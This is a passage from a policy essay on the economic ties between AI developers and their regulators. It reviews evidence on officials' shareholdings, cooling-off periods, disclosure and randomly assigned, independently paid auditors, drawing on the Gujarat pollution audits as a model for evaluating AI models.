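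Coding the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion. One coder had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. The team then limited that label to explicit threats and dropped it from the article, but another team could reasonably have defined it differently.

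News coverage can show that a company used a tactic, when this became public and how the company or its allies defended it. For example, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. But several of the 27 patterns do not involve a change in policy. A company that breaks copyright law counts, and so does an official who repeats an industry argument, even if the official sincerely agrees with it. Such findings could help with the third step of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but they do not address the first two.

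The paper calls its approach descriptive and does not try to measure how much capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the team says it cannot draw a causal link between the companies' attempts and citizens' loss of influence. The paper's call to treat capture as an emergency therefore rests on a judgement about the stakes as well as on the 249 instances.

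Public comments are a more complete record, because US agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. One theory of capture predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material, which would be visible in these comments.

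Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of it.

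This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies in public comments. Companies may still have influence, since a developer that can meet officials privately has less need to write a well-sourced comment. Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was meant to prove, and they could not test whether any comment changed a rule because many of the proceedings have not yet produced one.

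### Comparing officials before and after they trade

Legislators who own shares in an industry may differ from their colleagues in many other ways, so the research on votes to rescue banks and carmakers found an association between ownership and votes but couldn't prove that one caused the other. A stronger design follows the same people over time. Members of the US Congress must report most share trades within 45 days, so a researcher can find out roughly when a member bought or sold shares in Nvidia or Microsoft and compare the member's votes, bills and questions in hearings before and after the trade.

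In a hypothetical example, legislators who sold their AI shares supported stricter AI rules in 40% of votes before the sale and 52% afterwards. Over the same period, support among colleagues who never owned such shares rose from 50% to 55%. Something that affected everyone, such as news of an accident, probably explains 5 points of the sellers' 12-point rise. The other 7 points might be the effect of selling. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

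The main weakness of comparing legislators' votes before and after they sell AI shares is that they choose when to sell. Growing alarm about AI may lead a legislator both to sell the shares and to start voting for strict rules. Forced sales are better evidence, such as when a new ethics rule requires a whole group to sell or a takeover turns their shares into cash. A researcher can also check whether the sellers' votes began to change before the sale, or changed just as much on subjects unrelated to AI. Either result would suggest that something other than the sale changed their votes.

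The design could also underestimate the effect of owning shares, because a legislator who keeps a shareholder's outlook after selling would show no change. Some voters in the experiments with small investments seem to have kept that outlook after they sold.

Researchers could make a similar comparison for officials who later join a developer, as in the research on patent examiners, but they would need many comparable decisions by different officials. If an agency assigned models to reviewers by lot, for example, researchers could compare reviewers who used to work for developers with those who did not, knowing that neither group had received easier cases. If the agency reviewed only a few dozen models a year, it would take a long time to get a clear answer.

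### Tracing a company's words into law

Companies often ask for specific wording in a law, and sometimes lawmakers adopt it. To trace these requests, a researcher can collect every draft of the law and every submission about it, then search for passages that appeared in a submission before they appeared in the law. Someone must then judge whether each passage changes what companies have to do. Numbers are the easiest to trace. If a draft covers models above a certain threshold of computing power, a company asks for a threshold ten times higher, and the next draft uses that figure, the request is a plausible cause of the change.

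Matching words can mislead, because the company and the official may both have copied an older technical standard, or the official may already have planned the change. Researchers should therefore also count the requests that officials rejected and compare the industry's success rate with other groups'. If officials accept 30% of requests from companies and 30% of those from consumer groups, a long list of successful company requests is weaker evidence that companies have special influence.

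Officials' references to a submission do not prove that it influenced them either. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially from well-funded groups, apparently to protect their rules from legal challenge. Other research that Tran and colleagues summarise found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computer analyses of comments have found at most weak links between comments and final rules.

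Searching a law's final text for wording that a company proposed works worst when the company wants no law at all, which is the outcome that critics of AI developers fear most. Such a company has no wording to propose, and if it succeeds, there is no final text to search.

### Randomised surveys

Random assignment solves the problem that people with financial ties differ from people without them. In the seven-country survey, proposals were randomly assigned to mention safety or not, so differences between respondents cannot explain why those that mentioned it did better. The survey did not randomise anything about money, but a similar one could. Researchers could tell a random subset of respondents that a testing rule would lower the value of a typical retirement account by $500, and ask everyone what shares they own. If the warning reduced support for the rule much more among shareholders,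 that would be evidence that they were protecting their investments.

Researchers could remind a random half of a group of officials about careers in the AI industry, then ask the whole group to judge an invented case, such as whether to delay a model with a particular fault. Giving serving officials AI shares as an experiment would be unethical. A difference between the halves would show that thinking about such jobs can affect officials' judgement, but not that it does so in real decisions, where colleagues, lawyers and journalists are watching. Officials may also guess the purpose of the survey or refuse to take part.

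Field experiments avoid some of these problems. One experiment, in which congressional offices learned that some visitors were donors, recorded real meetings, but it measured access rather than votes.

### How many legislators a study needs

Even a good design can fail because there are too few legislators. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives hold AI shares and 335 do not, and that a vote on an AI law splits the House evenly. If shares made no difference, the two groups would still rarely vote in exactly the same proportions. The standard error measures the typical size of the gap that chance would produce:

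√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/335) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 11 points. But if shares really shifted votes by 11 points, the observed gap would still fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. The effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 16 points, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual target.

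| True effect of holding shares | Chance that one vote reveals it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 14% |
| 8 points | 29% |
| 12 points | 56% |
| 16 points | 80% |
| 20 points | 94% |

The estimated effects of the bank and car rescues were between 5 and 8 points, and a study of one AI vote would probably miss an effect that small. Finding no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that shares are harmless. A significant result could also mislead, because if the true effect were 5 points, the study would find a significant result only if it observed a gap of at least 11 points, more than twice the true effect.

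Studying more votes has limited benefit because a legislator who dislikes regulation will tend to vote against it every time. Ten completely independent votes would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 16 points to about 5. But if lasting differences between legislators account for half of the variation in votes, even hundreds of votes could not reliably reveal an effect smaller than about 11 points.

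Following the same people before and after a trade removes these lasting differences. With ten votes before and ten after, comparing as few as 20 sellers with the 335 members without shares would be enough to detect an effect of about 10 points. This assumes members are free to vote as they wish. When everyone follows their party, the votes contain no information about the effect of shares, and a researcher would do better to study amendments, committee work or the bills members choose to sponsor.

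### Data that governments could publish

Researchers could use these designs much more widely if governments published:

- The shareholdings and trades of legislators and senior officials, in a searchable file with exact dates and much narrower ranges of value than present forms use.
- Every draft of an AI rule, with its date, and all the submissions that officials received about it, including those sent outside a formal consultation.
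- A log of officials' meetings and calls with developers, investors and campaign groups, with the date and subject of each.
- For each model that officials review, the risk threshold they set beforehand, the number of days they tested it, and any conditions or exemptions. They could delay details that would help an attacker.
- Who handled each decision, who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, and where these officials worked in the years before and after. Code numbers could replace the names of junior staff.

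## Rules that limit dependence, and how well they work

Most rules limiting officials' financial ties to industry rest more on common sense than on evidence, because governments adopted them long before researchers tried to measure the effects of those ties. The best-tested reform comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors became far more honest once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

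### Selling shares or stepping aside

The main American law on conflicts of interest is section 208 of the federal criminal code. It bars executive-branch employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An official who breaks the law can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the breach was wilful. Officials comply by recusing themselves or selling the asset. Those who sell can often defer the tax on their gains by moving the money into diversified funds or government bonds.

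A decision about one company's model is a particular matter, and a rule for a single industry usually is too, but a policy that affects the whole economy is not. The law also exempts the president, the vice president and members of Congress, so it does not apply to President Trump's investments in data centre companies.

Ethics regulations exempt diversified funds and small holdings. Officials have long been able to own up to $15,000 of a company's shares and still rule on a case involving that company. In the earlier model of a safety rule, a holding that small barely affects an official with a little public spirit, which suggests that this exemption is harmless. Even with $2 million in an S&P 500 fund, including some $800,000 in large technology companies, the same official would prefer a rule about 96% as strict as the best one, because the holding is so small relative to those companies'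 total value.

An agency can also waive the law if it finds that an official's interest is not substantial enough to affect their work. On 28 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission granted a waiver to an official in its inspector general's office who owned shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. According to NOTUS's *‘Huge Red Flag’*, the shares made up 10% of the official's assets apart from property. The official was investigating an unrelated party and would probably have to demand records from the three companies. The waiver did not cover any other dealings with the companies.

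This conflict seems fairly mild, since the companies were supplying evidence rather than defending themselves. But Craig Holman of Public Citizen told NOTUS that the commission should have made the official sell the shares or given the work to someone else. The secrecy is more troubling. Of the more than 250 waivers agencies have issued since Trump took office, only this one hides the official's name and position, so outsiders can't check whether the same person later handled a case against one of the three companies.

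The law also depends on officials resolving conflicts of interest before they act. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) relays two ProPublica reports of officials who apparently did not. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, shut down investigations into cryptocurrency companies while he still held at least $159,000 in cryptocurrency that he had promised to sell. Gavin Kliger, an aide in the Department of Government Efficiency, helped oversee mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau while he owned up to $365,000 of shares in companies the bureau regulates. Both men may have been carrying out policies the administration wanted anyway. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute under section 208, and it seldom does, so officials risk little by selling late.

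### Share trading in Congress

The STOCK Act of 2012 forbids members of Congress to trade on private information from their work and requires them to report trades within 45 days. They may still own shares in any company and vote on bills that affect the share price. The usual penalty for a late report is $200, and prosecutors charged no member under the Act in its first ten years.

On 22 July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act by 232 votes to 198, Semafor reported. The bill would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded shares, and require them to give seven days' public notice before selling any, according to *House Passes Steil's Congressional Stock Trading Ban* (2026), from Congressman Bryan Steil's office. They could keep the shares they already owned. The bill exempts the president, and Republicans added an unrelated voter identification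 requirement, which the Democrat Joe Morelle called a "poison pill", according to Fortune (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill over that requirement at its first procedural vote at the end of September, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

A stricter bipartisan proposal, the Restore Trust in Congress Act, would ban members from owning individual shares and give current members 180 days to sell. Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Roll Call (2026) that the House bill was "a paper tiger" by comparison. Five watchdog groups supported the stricter bill, but it never reached a full House vote, according to NOTUS's *House Lawmakers Pass Bill Restricting Congressional Stock Trading*.

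The two bills address different problems. A ban on buying would stop a member from buying shares to profit from advance news of a decision on chip exports. A member who already has $1 million of Nvidia shares would still have a reason to protect their price, and might even become less willing to sell, since they could not buy the shares back. Only a forced sale would remove that incentive, though it might not change many votes, given the modest effects that Peterson and Grose found for bank and car shares.

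Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Semafor reported in July that Democrats promised to act on their own if they won the House. They won it in November.

### Cooling-off periods

American cooling-off rules mostly restrict whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and Cabinet members may not lobby senior officials anywhere in the executive branch for two years. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. The head of a government testing institute could therefore join a developer the day after resigning and explain how the institute works, as long as someone else did the lobbying.

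Procurement law goes further. An official with a leading role in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the winning company for a year. The Sanders bill would ban commissioners from industry jobs for five years, which is much stricter than either rule.

For two years after leaving their posts, British ministers and senior civil servants must seek advice about new jobs and normally may not lobby the government. The committee that reviewed Rishi Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic had no power to stop anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished that committee in October 2025 and divided its work between the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission.

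Former European Union commissioners may not lobby the Commission on their old subjects for two years, or three in the case of a former president. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and their institution can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with its interests. This power to forbid the job itself could limit officials' dependence on future employers more than American law does. However, the European Ombudsman examined 100 of the Commission's decisions in 2022 and found that the Commission had rarely used it.

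Some evidence suggests that these rules restrict something valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after the senator left office, apparently because clients had been paying for access to that senator. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman (2014) found that fewer senior congressional staff became registered lobbyists after Congress tightened its waiting rules in 2007, although some may have done similar work under another title. Neither study tested whether officials made different decisions while still in government, which matters more for AI safety.

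A short waiting period probably can't remove the appeal of a very well-paid job. Suppose an official earning $200,000 a year expects to earn $1 million a year at a developer for the next five years. A complete one-year ban on taking the job would cost the official $800,000 and still leave a gain of $3.2 million. A much longer ban would weaken the incentive to please a developer, but it might also weaken any incentive to do tough, skilful work to impress a future employer, as the lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission may have done.

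### Disclosure and its side effects

Disclosure leaves a financial tie in place and relies on other people to allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that this can fail badly. In an experiment with 147 students, some estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others, who could examine the jars closely, advised them on the value.

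Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but the rest earned more when it was too high. For about half of the advisers with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under their advice disclosed it to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
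|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators increased their discount by only about $2.50. The estimators' answers came close to the true value on average because people tended to underestimate the jars' value, but individual answers were more scattered and so less accurate. Estimators also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

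Later experiments had mixed results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not think that disclosure made deception more acceptable, and disclosure had no overall effect. In other experiments, professional financial and medical advisers usually gave less biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, perhaps because disclosure reminded them of their duty to clients. An AI evaluator with a strong professional code might react the same way.

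Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose between a payment that rewarded accurate estimates and a larger one that created a conflict by rewarding high estimates. The larger payment was chosen by 63% of advisers when they could keep their choice secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. The people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it. In another version of the experiment, advisers had no choice of payment, and disclosure made their advice more biased.

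For AI oversight, this suggests that disclosure could discourage a professor from taking a consulting fee or an evaluator from holding shares. Disclosure is much less promising for an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, because it cannot do its work without that tie. Disclosure also has to reach the people who use the advice. Members of Congress have published their shareholdings for decades, and many still own shares in companies their work affects.

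### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently inventing their readings, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly.

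Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of these into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
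- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings under the old system. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and nearly three-quarters of their readings fell just below it. The repeat tests found that 59% of factories were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

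The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them. This is good evidence that incentives caused the false reports more than the auditors' character did.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that several of the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

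This pattern arose because honest reports improved behaviour mainly where factories expected a serious penalty. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests paying for accuracy helped. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

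Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with factories, so officials cannot choose either, and the factories pay a fixed price.

### Independent payment for AI evaluators

Under a similar system for AI, developers would pay a levy into a common fund. A public body would pick an evaluator for each new model at random from a list of qualified ones, and another team would repeat some of the tests. The testing firm in the earlier example expected to lose more by writing a harsh report than by writing a misleadingly mild one. If the developer could not choose its tester, a harsh report would no longer lose the firm contracts, but a misleadingly mild one could still ruin its reputation, so honest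 reporting would be more profitable.

AI tests are harder to check than pollution readings, such as the amount of ammonia in a water sample, because experts may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. Repeating the tests would still expose some choices that favour the developer, such as counting an attempt as a success when the model cheated.

Another difficulty is that only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. A developer could try to stay on good terms with every evaluator. A new evaluator would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a long time. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access, or a developer could punish a strict one by withholding information.

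The European Union's AI Act contains some of these elements. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the most powerful models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. But the EU's code of practice lets developers choose the outside evaluators for their regular tests. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has a similar gap. It charges the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to fund public supervision, but each platform also hires its own auditor.

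American plans are further from the Gujarat model. AI companies agreed to outside auditors in the accord they signed with Trump in September, but the accord isn't legally binding, so it can't stop them from choosing the auditors themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that volunteered for certification would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

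These private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, which might produce better tests than a single regulator would. The government would oversee them, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Still, a developer that can choose its certifier has much the same power as a factory that can choose its auditor. Assigning certifiers at random would remove this power, but also much of the competition the proposal relies on.

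A common fund can also create a new dependence if the industry influences its size. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates with them over the programme every five years. A levy set by a fixed formula in law would give AI developers less opportunity to bargain.

### Public expertise and public money

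Governments that employ people who can test models rely less on developers' claims about them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding the AI field from sources independent of industry. They also call for more transparency, stricter ethics rules, procedural safeguards and better civil society access to policymakers. Their interviews show why experts worry about industry influence, but they did not test whether these remedies would reduce it.

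Research on American state legislatures offers some support. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that states with fewer resources for making policy were more likely to adopt bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of businesses and conservative legislators that drafts model laws. Other differences between these states might explain the correlation, but it is what one would expect if legislators without their own researchers accept help from whoever offers it.

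Public employment can't remove every tie to AI developers. To compete with them for staff, the British AI Security Institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but far less than the equity at a leading developer. Its researchers may therefore still hope for industry jobs.

The EU supplements its own staff with a panel of outside scientists, set up under the AI Act. The panel can alert the AI Office to serious risks from a model, and an alert may lead to a formal evaluation. Members must be independent of any AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. These rules deal well with current jobs and shareholdings, but have less effect on a scientist who hopes to join a developer later, or whose students hope to.

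Public money can support critics outside government too. California lets consumer groups that take part in utility cases claim their costs if the regulator finds that they contributed substantially to its decision. Customers ultimately cover these costs through their bills. The scheme gives groups a reason to bring useful evidence, though a group might worry that annoying the regulator would put its claim at risk. A levy on an industry can also pay for a campaign against it, as the surcharge that helped to win plain cigarette packaging in Thailand did.

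Groups that accept public money may come to depend on politicians instead of companies. In 2024, after conservative politicians had objected, the European Commission told environmental groups that they could no longer use certain EU grants to lobby its officials or members of the European Parliament. A fund for AI watchdogs would need an independent board and several years of guaranteed income to withstand similar pressure.

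### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members do not need campaign money, and few would expect a job at an AI developer. A company cannot build relationships with them years in advance because nobody knows who will be chosen. On the earlier estimates, a typical member would own less than a proportionate share of the AI industry, so self-interest would incline them to favour strict rules.

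Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 is the best-known example. Ninety-nine citizens considered the near-total ban on abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for years. About 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. In the referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly's views were evidently close to the public's, although most people are more familiar with abortion than with AI testing.

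Governments can ignore a citizens' assembly when they dislike its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of a 150-person French climate assembly "without filter", but his government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in 2024, and their recommendations were not binding either.

The organisers also choose the question and the experts, and economic dependence can affect the assembly through those choices. If most of the scientists who brief an assembly have industry grants, its members will hear from the same people as legislators do. An assembly could reasonably decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, since that is a question of values, but it would need trustworthy evaluators to tell it how large the reduction is.

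### Do strict rules shut out the experts?

The most serious objection to all these rules is that they exclude from government people who understand AI, many of whom have worked for developers or own equity in them. Someone who must sell shares, accept a much lower salary and then wait years before returning to industry may decide not to join.

The FDA's experience suggests that conflict-of-interest rules can make it difficult to recruit experts. In 2007 Congress made it harder for scientists with ties to drug companies to serve on the agency's advisory committees. The agency had trouble filling seats, and Congress loosened the rules in 2012.

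Research on the same committees suggests that banning every tie may be unnecessary. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied almost 1,400 FDA advisers and found that those with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review tended to vote in its favour. Advisers with ties to several competing companies did not. An AI agency could apply this by keeping a former OpenAI engineer away from decisions about OpenAI or about individual models from its rivals, while using their knowledge elsewhere. But ties to several developers would not cancel out when an agency writes a rule for the whole industry.

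Many rules also address a person's financial tie to a developer without excluding the person. Ian Hogarth sold his stakes in AI companies and then led the British taskforce. An engineer with shares in a listed developer can sell them once the lock-up ends, but an engineer with shares in a private company may not find a buyer. In that case, an agency could let the engineer advise on technical questions and have someone else make the decision. It could also grant a waiver, provided it published the engineer's name and the reasons.

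*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws lessons from movements against the tobacco and oil industries, including binding rules on contact between government and industry and a clearer separation between public and private interests. Health ministries lose little by limiting meetings with cigarette makers, because they don't need the companies' help to know that smoking kills. AI officials often need information that only developers have, so a public record of every meeting would be a better starting point for them than a near-ban on contact.

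The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence against the objection, because it excluded nobody. The regulator's certified auditors did the work under both systems, and more of them volunteered for the new one than it could use. They already knew how to measure pollution accurately but needed a system that rewarded them for doing so. AI evaluators might respond the same way if the fees were high enough to attract good ones.

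### Which tool cuts which tie

The table pairs the main ties with the tools that could weaken them. These include whistleblower protection and the separation of public funds from regulators, which earlier sections covered.

| Economic tie | Tool | Evidence that the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of officials and legislators | Forced sale or recusal, with few and public waivers | Weak: owning shares may modestly affect votes, but no study has measured the effect of a forced sale |
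| Hope of an industry job | Cooling-off period | Weak: fewer congressional staff became lobbyists, with no evidence about their decisions in office |
| Fees and gifts that experts can refuse | Disclosure | Moderate: it discouraged conflicts in laboratory experiments |
| Evaluators' fees from developers | Random assignment, a common fund and repeat tests | Strong for pollution audits, none yet for AI |
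| Evaluators' need for access to models | Legal right to test | None yet |
| Reliance on industry's expertise | Technical staff in government | Weak: a correlation among American states |
| Advocacy groups' reliance on donors with AI wealth | Public funding through an independent board | Weak: a few cases from other fields |
| Legislators' need for campaign money | Citizens' assemblies on some questions | Weak: good examples, but governments can ignore them |
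| Employees' unvested equity | Whistleblower protection | None yet for AI developers |
| Government shares in developers | Separation of the fund from the regulator | Weak: a comparison of three countries' tobacco policies |
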